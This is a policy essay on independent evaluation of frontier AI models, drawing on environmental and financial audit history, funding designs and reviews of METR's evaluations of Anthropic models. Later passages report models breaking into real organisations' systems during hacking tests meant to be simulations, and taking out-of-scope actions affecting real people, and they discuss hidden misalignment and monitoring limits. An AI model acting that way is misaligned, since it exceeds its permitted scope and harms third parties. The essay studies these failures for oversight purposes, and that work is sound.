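A developer that mainly wants to reassure its customers may leave a good evaluator for a more lenient one, so competition may not protect quality as it normally does when buyers can leave a bad seller. Evaluators notice which firms get rehired, and a firm can come to profit from a reputation for leniency.

A developer that shops around for an evaluator can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators each independently miss a dangerous capability 10% of the time. If a developer with a dangerous model hires one of them, it has a 10% chance of a clean report. If it can try all five in turn and publish only a clean report, its chance rises to 41% (1 − 0.9^5). If it had to publish all five reports, the chance that every one was clean would be one in 100,000. Real evaluators' mistakes overlap, so the true figures would be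 less extreme, but extra evaluators would still endanger the public rather than protect it if the developer could choose which report to publish.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer has shopped around for an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues describe most evaluation contracts as confidential, one-off deals, and say that regulators and the public seldom see the terms on scope, access and publication. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the developers' own account, says that developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment is.

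### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who reported to the factory and to the state's pollution board.

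The system had most of the formal features of a profession. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a certificate that they renewed every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than the cost of taking the readings properly, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

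Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and kept the old system in one of them. In the other, they made these changes for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
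- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had raised money for.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

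Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For fine particles in the air, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

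The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Better auditors joining the trial cannot explain this, because some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. This is evidence against relying mainly on training and codes to fix evaluation, since the same firms, with the same certificates and the same threat of being struck off, reported more honestly under the new terms.

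About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap. Capping their readings shrinks the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The reductions came mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The board kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limits, so even honest reports gave plants slightly above them little reason to clean up.

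The trial cannot show which change helped most, because random assignment, central payment, a much higher fee and back-checks all began together, and the researchers had too few plants to test each one separately. They also argued that some of the changes would not work alone. An assigned auditor paid a generous flat fee could still invent readings if nobody checked them. An auditor who faced back-checks but relied on the plant for next year's work would still have a reason to please it.

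Accuracy pay is a partial exception, since it came a year later. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. But accuracy pay began at the same time for every plant under the new system, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state, and software now picks the auditor. But officials had not introduced on-site re-checks by 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The trial never tested random assignment and fixed fees without these re-checks, which were the part of the reform most likely to catch an auditor who invents readings.

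Random assignment has since spread, at least in written rules. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require it for environmental audits but leave fees to later guidelines. Another clause lets auditors accept work assigned by the company under audit, which could undo much of the benefit.

### Enron's auditor and the credit rating agencies

Reputation is the main reason to hope that evaluators can resist the people who pay them. A well-known evaluator has more to lose from a bad report than a small audit firm in Gujarat, and a clean report is worth little to a developer if nobody trusts the firm that signed it. But Arthur Andersen and the large credit rating agencies failed even though they had codes of conduct and famous names to protect.

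Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it audited Enron, an energy company that hid debts and inflated its profits. Andersen's accountants were subject to the AICPA's code, which put the public first. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Because of the consulting, Andersen had more money to lose if it upset Enron, and it was auditing work it had helped to design.

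In February 2001, senior people at Andersen discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and they kept Enron. Carl Bass, a partner in the group that advised Andersen's audit teams on difficult questions, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron's work. Enron went bankrupt that December, and Andersen collapsed the following year. Bass had done what colleagues are supposed to do under a professional code, but Enron could have him removed without changing auditors.

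The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. It also created a board to oversee audit firms and made independent directors, instead of executives, responsible for hiring the auditor and setting its fee, though the company still pays. Three former chairmen of the SEC also wanted to require companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

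Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Investors paid for ratings until about 1970, when agencies began to charge the companies and banks that sell the debt. In 2004 an international body of securities regulators published a code for the agencies, and the largest ones adopted codes based on it. Over the next few years, these agencies gave their highest rating to thousands of securities built from risky mortgages. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies and pay only for the rating it wanted to use. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

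Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of this failure, but who paid for the ratings probably mattered too. Duflo and colleagues cite a study comparing ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. In another study they cite, staff who monitored existing ratings at one agency were more accurate than the business-minded team that issued them, so the agency apparently had people who could have produced better ratings.

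In 2008 the attorney general of New York reached a deal with the main credit rating agencies that required them to charge for their early reviews, so a bank would owe money even to an agency it rejected. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 increased public oversight of the agencies and restricted the other services they could sell to issuers. The Senate had voted to have a board choose which agencies would rate new securities of the kind that had failed, but the final law told the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC never put it into practice, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies for most ratings.

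After both scandals, lawmakers added oversight and limited side business but still let the party being judged control the fee. Established firms had built their business on that arrangement. AI evaluation has few such firms so far, so it is easier to choose another arrangement now than after large auditors come to depend on developers' fees.

### Where evaluators get their money

Commercial evaluators, including large firms such as Accenture and Schellman, charge fees. Another, Irregular, tests AI models for security risks and sells its services to developers. It raised $80 million from investors in 2025. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN concedes that people will always suspect bias in "a pay-for-play business". He proposes that accreditors oversee the auditors. In the same piece, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company,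 says pure independence is nearly impossible in a field this undeveloped.

METR is funded by donations and grants. It refuses developers' money but accepts free access to their models. An evaluator that loses a grant can look for another, but only Anthropic can give access to an unreleased Anthropic model. Because METR refuses fees, a developer can't punish it by withholding payment, but can still withhold access, which is the more powerful punishment.

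Transluce also relies on donations, but accepts them from developers' employees. Brundage's institute, AVERI, has accepted money from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, has also donated to AVERI. An insurer has an interest in more, and perhaps stricter, auditing, so its money creates a different bias from a developer's.

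Taxpayers fund the government institutes that test models in Britain and the United States. The Frontier Model Forum admits that the field still lacks a sustainable way to pay for other assessments. Donations have been enough for a handful of reviews a year, but far more work will need funding if laws begin to require audits of every large developer.

### Designs for AI

The main proposals give the choice of evaluator to different people, and so change who benefits when a report is too kind.

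| Design | Who chooses | Who pays | Who gains from a lenient report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-selected IVO | The developer | The developer | The developer, and the IVO if it is rehired |
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | Developers jointly | Developers, and managers who need their contributions |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator | The developer at a fixed fee, or taxpayers | The developer, and a regulator that wants to avoid a fight |
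| Public evaluator | The government | Taxpayers or an industry levy | The developer, and a government that wants its AI industry to win |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The developer, and the insurer if the loss would be too big to pay |

**Developer-selected IVOs.** The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a version he compares to bank supervision, and Fathom turned it into model legislation. Supporters argue that private experts understand AI better than officials do and can update their methods faster, and that competition will reward the best methods.

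In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil replies that competition would instead reward leniency, as it did with credit ratings. Governments could revoke the licences of lenient IVOs, but Weil argues that this would require the same expertise that governments lack, which was the reason to use private verifiers. He overstates this a little, because checking a sample of someone's work takes fewer experts than doing all of it. The Gujarat researchers, for example, learned a great deal by repeating a fifth of the readings.

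Hadfield's model has a bigger difficulty with catastrophic risk. A government can hold a private regulator to a target for car crashes, which happen every day, but it would learn only after a rare disaster that an IVO had been too lenient. Fathom partly accepts the limits of competition. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that checks on catastrophic risk should be mandatory, and that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than mandatory ones.

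If developers keep choosing their evaluators, they could at least make it harder to drop one quietly. An American listed company that changes auditors must tell the public within four business days and describe any recent disagreements, and the former auditor must state whether it agrees with that account. AI developers could promise the same without waiting for a law.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10–50 million a year for companies that spend $19–100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund and move evaluators to a different company after a set period.

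No single developer could then punish a strict evaluator by withholding its fee. But developers could still refuse the evaluator access, and if contributions were voluntary, they could threaten to leave the fund as a group. Koivula and Tlaie want penalties for companies that retaliate, which a voluntary fund would have little power to impose. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money, although its members are the companies that the evaluators would judge. A compulsory levy would be safer, but it should use a different formula, because a developer that rents its computing power has little capital spending and would pay too little.

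**Assignment by a regulator** is closest to the design that worked in Gujarat, but that trial had dozens of audit firms doing fairly standard work, and each plant needed only about three days of visits a year. Frontier evaluators are fewer and more specialised, so a random draw might send a group that studies hacking to assess biological risks. The regulator would have to draw from a short list of evaluators qualified for each job, and on some subjects there might be only one or two.

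A newly assigned evaluator would also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has to learn a client's books, and the same reasoning applies to evaluators. Longer assignments give the evaluator more time to become friendly with the developer, but they are worth having if the developer cannot end them early.

Another drawback of assignment is that evaluators no longer win work by doing it well. In Gujarat, paying for accuracy partly restored the incentive to do well, but it depended on a second team being able to measure the same chimney. Evaluators of AI models could earn bonuses for finding capabilities planted in test models, but paying them for every danger they reported in a real model would reward false alarms.

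**Public evaluators.** A government can also employ evaluators itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, finance and medical software. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves when risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, claims were expensive to verify and information was sensitive. They were also more involved in industries with few large companies. Frontier AI has all of these features.

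Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors, under public supervision, could handle much of the rest, including reviews of a company's governance and security. They roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, whom it could fund through taxes and industry fees.

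The study describes what governments do but did not measure whether it works. Aviation gives reason not to assume that it does. Public bodies are heavily involved there, but the US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Governments may also struggle to match developers' salaries. A government that uses a company's models in its armed forces, or hopes the company will beat foreign rivals, may not want to hear that the models are unsafe. A public evaluator would need a protected budget and the right to publish its findings.

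**Mandatory insurance.** Weil's own proposal would require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay the resulting claims, so it would want an accurate evaluation and could make safety fixes a condition of cover. It could hire the same specialists as an IVO, but they would answer to a company that loses money if they are wrong. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay.

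Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, the American product tester, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who wanted to know whether electrical equipment was safe. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and he thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn. But much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never bought it. The Institute for Law & AI has argued that an insurer covering most developers would also have a reason to fund safety research that helps all of them, which a single developer would tend to neglect.

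The design is weakest for catastrophes, because an insurer cannot lose more than it has. If a disaster would cost *L*, the insurer can pay at most *K*, and the yearly chance of the disaster is *p*, then the insurer's expected yearly loss is

*p* × min(*L*, *K*)

One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a disaster that costly has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected harm to the public is $16 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. An evaluation that led to a fix halving the risk would be worth $8 billion a year to the public but just $5 million to the insurer, so the insurer would spend far too little on looking for the danger.

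Weil accepts that insurers would have no more at stake in such cases than a paid auditor. He would keep public oversight of extreme risks, make insurers disclose their risk assessments, and have courts award punitive damages after near misses. He also expects precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and monitoring, to reduce catastrophic risk. Some would, but an insurer could price everyday chatbot errors well and learn almost nothing about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

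Even smaller losses are hard to price. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* identifies the lack of past losses as the central problem. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had much data on either. The nuclear case also shows insurers' limits, since in 1957 American insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor and the government promised up to $500 million more.

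Insurers also cannot see which AI models a business uses or whether its safety controls exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Mandatory cover would help if it gave insurers a right to inspect developers. For now, many insurers are moving away from covering AI. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that new standard wording for excluding AI from American policies took effect in January 2026, and that policies that explicitly cover AI remain the exception.

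Insurance is therefore most promising for harms frequent enough to price and small enough to cover. For catastrophic risks, public evaluators look like the better choice when the evidence is too sensitive to share widely, and assigned private evaluators look better when several competent groups are available. In either case, someone would have to repeat a sample of the tests, the part of the experiment that Gujarat left out.

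## Peer review and inspection of finished evaluations

The Gujarat researchers caught bad audits by sending a second team to repeat some of the readings. Accountants check an audit by reading its file and seldom redo the work. The file records what the auditors tested, what they found and how they reached their opinion. The United States uses both peer review, in which other practitioners read the file, and inspection, in which a public or independent regulator reads it.

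### How accounting checks finished audits

The AICPA runs peer review for firms that audit private companies, charities, pension plans and local governments. Each firm goes through it about every three years, and most states make this a condition of the firm's licence.

1. The firm hires another accounting firm to review it. Two firms may not review each other.
2. The reviewer studies the firm's quality controls and picks a cross-section of its recent audits, with extra weight on risky ones. If the firm audits pension plans, the sample must include at least one.
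3. The reviewer reads those files, questions staff and grades the firm "pass", "pass with deficiencies" or "fail".
4. A committee of accountants decides whether to accept the report. It can order training or a follow-up review.

The public sees only some of the reports, mainly those of firms that have joined AICPA groups requiring publication.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron, inspects firms that audit listed companies. It inspects a firm with more than 100 such clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. The board's staff choose which audits to inspect, mostly by risk and partly at random. They concentrate on the parts of each audit where mistakes are most likely, question the audit team and send the firm written criticisms. The published report describes each audit in which the firm lacked enough evidence for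 its opinion, but does not name the company. The board does not publish criticisms of the firm's quality controls if the firm deals with them within 12 months.

In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found this lack of evidence in 39% of the audits it examined, down from 46% a year earlier. For the four largest firms, the figure was 20%, down from 26%. The true rate across all audits is probably lower, because inspectors favor audits that are more likely to have problems. A deficient audit doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong.

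Most firms pass peer review, but a pass is weak evidence that any single audit was done well. For a study published in 2015, the US Department of Labor examined 400 pension plan audits and found major deficiencies in 39% of them. Many of the firms responsible had passed peer review. The department found major deficiencies in 30% when it repeated the study in 2023.

Inspection has failed in other ways. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG employees then reviewed and altered some of those files. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

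A regulator also depends on politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the provision did not survive the Senate. The SEC's chairman then asked the PCAOB's chair to resign. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and three other new members, and approved a 2026 budget about 9% smaller than the previous one.

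### What each system achieves

Peer review did give clients useful information. *The credibility of self-regulation* (2005), by Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox, examined about 1,000 peer review reports from 1997 to 2003, when firms that audited listed companies still reviewed one another. Firms gained clients after a clean report and lost clients after a critical one. *Is self-regulated peer review effective at signaling audit quality?* (2009), by Jeffrey Casterella, Kevan Jensen and Robert Knechel, used an insurer's records of malpractice claims. Firms whose reviewers had found more weaknesses were more likely to face a claim later.

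Casterella and colleagues' evidence is the stronger of the two, because a malpractice claim is at least a rough sign of bad work, whereas clients might respond to a peer review report even if it was wrong. But they studied small and regional firms. Among the largest firms, peer review rarely found anything serious, and Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean report within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy.

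*Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman, 2010) found that clients did not respond to the PCAOB's reports in the first years of inspection. Lennox and Pittman argued that the public knew less about audit firms than it had under peer review, since the new reports gave no overall grade and hid the criticisms of quality controls. Later studies disagree about how much the reports reveal. Katherine Gunny and Tracey Zhang (2013) found that serious criticism was associated with weaker audits at small firms but not at the largest. Daniel Aobdia and Nemit Shroff (2017) found that foreign auditors gained 4–6% in market share after the PCAOB published a report on them. This may be because clients outside the United States had less reason to trust their auditors beforehand, so they learned more from an inspection.

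Inspection can improve audits even if clients ignore the inspectors' reports. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whom worked in countries that refused to admit the PCAOB's inspectors. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. Countries that refused inspectors may differ in other ways, but the results suggest that auditors work harder when an outsider may review their work.

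Judging by these studies, peer review probably informed clients better because it gave a grade, and inspection probably did more to change auditors' work because the firm could not choose the inspector. AI evaluators could have both advantages, since nothing prevents an outside body from choosing the reviewer and publishing a grade.

The change may also have driven out weak auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small auditors that stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. On average, they had done worse work than the auditors that stayed. The field of AI evaluation could not sustain losses at anything like that rate, and a first round of reviews would do more good by correcting weak evaluators than by driving them out.

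### When the reviewer is a rival or a friend

Hospitals have long asked doctors to judge colleagues' work, and a case from Oregon shows the danger of letting competitors do it. Timothy Patrick was a surgeon in Astoria, a small town with one hospital. Most of the hospital's doctors belonged to a private clinic. Patrick had worked there, but he turned down a partnership and opened a competing practice. The clinic's doctors then sent patients to surgeons as far as 50 miles away rather than to him. In 1981 one of the clinic's surgeons asked the hospital to review Patrick's right to practise there, and a committee recommended ending it, saying his care was substandard. Another clinic doctor chaired the panel that heard the case, and Patrick resigned before it could rule against him.

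He sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded $650,000, which the court tripled. An appeals court called the doctors' conduct "shabby, unprincipled and unprofessional" but held that they were immune because Oregon law required hospitals to review doctors. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988) the US Supreme Court restored the verdict. It held that private reviewers could share the state's immunity only if state officials actively supervised them and could overturn unfair decisions, a power Oregon's officials lacked.

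Congress had already responded to the jury's verdict with a 1986 law that protects medical reviewers from most damages claims. To be protected, reviewers must reasonably believe that they are improving care, make a reasonable effort to find the facts, and give the doctor notice and a fair hearing. The people who decide the case must not be in direct economic competition with the doctor. The law covers only medicine, so American evaluators who agreed to shun a colleague after a bad review might have to defend themselves in court, as the Astoria doctors did.

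AI evaluation is also a small field. METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and a few others test the same companies' models and need the same scarce access, so a harsh review could help the reviewer take a rival's place. But too much leniency seems the greater risk at present, because evaluators also write papers together and move between one another's organisations. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, has co-authors from METR, Transluce, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and SaferAI. An evaluator would find few reviewers who know the subject and have never worked with its staff.

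Medicine's rule against competitors would therefore exclude too many people if evaluators copied it exactly. A review panel could instead include one evaluator, to judge the methods, and a majority from outside the field, such as statisticians, security testers or biologists. The panel should also review the evaluation before anyone learns how the model behaved after release. In a 1991 experiment, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases. Each case had two versions that described the same care, but the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of anaesthetists who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one.

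### What a reviewer could check

Two METR evaluations of Anthropic's models show the kind of material a reviewer would have. In June, METR (2026) tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could automate AI research. In September, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could.

**Test design.** A reviewer would first ask whether the tests could have revealed the danger. In June, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find the upper limit of the model's abilities quickly. The tasks did not reveal that limit, and METR reported that it would need more hard tasks to find it by testing alone. METR was right to disclose this, because a reader who saw only the scores might have mistaken them for the limit.

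**Elicitation** is the effort to draw out what a model can do, for example with better instructions, extra tools or repeated attempts. A lazy evaluator who tries only one poor prompt can make a dangerous model look harmless. The reviewer needs to know what the evaluator tried, what it gave up on and which safeguards were active during the test. The amount of time the evaluator had with the model also matters. Anthropic gave METR 10 business days with Mythos 5.1 and let it read the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

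Transcripts record what the model did in each run, step by step. They can show that a model failed because of a broken tool, cheated, or did something nobody was looking for. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests that were supposed to be simulations. It had found them by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. That set contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

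The fourth case turned up before METR had reviewed anything, because staff had to put the file together for an outsider. It also shows why reviewers cannot rely on random samples alone. If 2% of transcripts contain a fault, a random sample of 150 will include at least one faulty transcript about 95% of the time. If only three in 141,000 do, the chance falls to about 0.3%. Reviewers need a random sample to find common faults, an automated search to find rare ones, and a check that the set of transcripts is complete.

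Two organisations can also read the same transcripts. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken actions outside the scope of a hacking test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its usual practice then but no longer is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) re-examined those runs for evidence about the model, and appeared alongside an independent report on the same incident. The independent report matters because Anthropic has an interest in an explanation that makes the incident look less serious.

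**The inference from result to conclusion** is the easiest part for a reviewer to check. In June, METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Because its tests had found no upper limit, METR relied on past trends and "a small amount of additional evidence" from Anthropic. In September, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and did its own testing of the model on only a few tasks. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. This doesn't make the conclusions wrong, but a reviewer should check some of the 212 scores and compare the first draft of the summary with the final text.

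### Secrecy, changing models and missing standards

Financial auditors keep their files and must show them to inspectors. Nobody has a similar right to see the file behind an AI evaluation. When a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's November study, the company declined because the redacted material could help other AI developers. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied on 4 December that this was a reason not to publish the material, but that the company could still show it to Parliament in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

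Byrne's distinction is a good one that reviewers could use too. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose something similar for details that could help someone build a weapon. The developer would leave these details out of its public report but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement about them in the report.

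STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It asks, among other things, whether a report

- explains which danger the test is relevant to, and what result would rule the danger in or out
- identifies the exact version of the model and the safeguards active during the test
- describes how the evaluator drew out the model's abilities
- gives the number of runs and the uncertainty in the scores
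- compares the model with human experts, or explains why it does not
- describes notable disagreements about what the results mean

The most valuable part of the first item is its second half, which requires evaluators to say what result would count as dangerous. An evaluator who does this before the test cannot easily explain the result away afterwards. STREAM asks reports to state whether the evaluator committed before testing.

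McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM grades only how an evaluation is reported. A bad evaluation can score well if its report describes it fully. Version 1 also covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A checklist works better if somebody refuses to accept incomplete reports. STREAM's effect will probably resemble that of CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials that many medical journals have endorsed. A 2012 Cochrane review by Lucy Turner and colleagues found that trials in those journals were reported somewhat more completely, though often still poorly.

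Another obstacle is that the original model may no longer be available. Developers replace models within months and change their safeguards more often, so a reviewer who repeats a test may be testing a different system. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that independent replication needs stable access to the same model even after the developer has released a newer one. They also note that evaluators get little time with models. Apollo Research and the UK institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

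Their paper sorts access into three levels, which would let an evaluator state in a few letters what it was able to see.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Where it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Put questions to the model and read its outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Also see some of the model's internal workings | Substantial | A significant jump in abilities |
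| AL3 | See all of them and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues think these levels match three standards of "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses but does not define. More access increases the risk that an evaluator will leak secrets or carry know-how from one developer to another. Charnock and colleagues expect precautions such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms to deal with most of this risk. A reviewer of a finished evaluation would need at least as much access as the evaluator had to tell a careless mistake from an unavoidable one.

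Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade confidence in an audit's result rather than the auditor's access. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At level 2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. They concede that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, so for now every evaluation rests partly on trust in the developer. They also want conclusions to expire when their assumptions stop holding, and they want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB.

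The last obstacle, and the hardest to remove, is that evaluators have no agreed standard of adequate work, whereas PCAOB inspectors can compare an audit with detailed auditing standards. The nearest thing is *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, including the United States, Britain and Japan. The guide tells evaluators to define what they are measuring first, to check that a test is neither too easy nor too hard, and to compare automated grading with human judgement on a sample of answers. It also tells them to record each change they make to the test along the way, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

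A reviewer would find that record extremely useful, because an evaluator who tries 20 versions of a test and reports only one can get almost any answer. But the guide covers only automated tests that others have already designed. It doesn't cover interpreting results, testing AI agents on long tasks, trying to break a model's safeguards, or testing how a model is inclined to behave. These make up most of the work in METR's recent evaluations.

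Even without a full standard, reviewers can check whether the evaluator did what the report describes, whether the evaluator left out results that mattered, and whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. They should be slower to fault an evaluator for choosing one reasonable method over another.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October review of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* is the closest thing AI evaluation has to a published peer review, though METR was checking a developer's self-assessment, not another evaluator's work.

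The section under review covers misalignment and makes its argument in eight claims. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that their known misalignment would probably do little harm. It considered severe, unnoticed misalignment that affected everything a model did "very unlikely", and misalignment that appeared only in certain situations a low risk. Its safeguards were likely to limit catastrophic harm from known misalignment and from misalignment limited to certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if unnoticed misalignment affected everything a model did. Anthropic also argued that it had considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, and that there was little risk that anyone had deliberately made a model misaligned. The section ends with a list of limitations and a description of how the company monitors its models. It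 also includes a review of the argument by Claude, though that review can hardly count as independent.

The claim about unnoticed misalignment shows why such an argument needs an outside reviewer. Anthropic supported it with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Each line made severe misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Whether they add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap, which a reviewer can examine without access to the model. For example, if the chance of misalignment is 20% beforehand and each line of evidence is three times as likely to appear with an aligned model, four independent lines reduce the chance to about 0.3%. If all four depend on the same tests, and so amount to one line, it falls only to about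 8%.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they did not test the models or go through the transcripts behind Anthropic's claims. Anthropic had engaged them before announcing its plans for embedded evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

METR agreed that the risk was low, but credited the limits of the models' abilities more than Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Abilities grow with each new model, so this reassurance will fade unless the safeguards improve. METR also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Anyone relying on the evaluation should probably give that finding more weight than the agreement about the current level of risk.

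Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, but readers cannot check METR's doubts about the company's monitoring because those doubts drew on examples that appear only in the internal report.

METR has written several reviews, working from different material each time. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, and the company answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. For the review it published in May, METR wrote a second version to account for changes that Anthropic planned to make, and released both versions with an appendix explaining the differences. Every reviewer who revises a review should publish both versions with a similar appendix, so that readers can see what changed.

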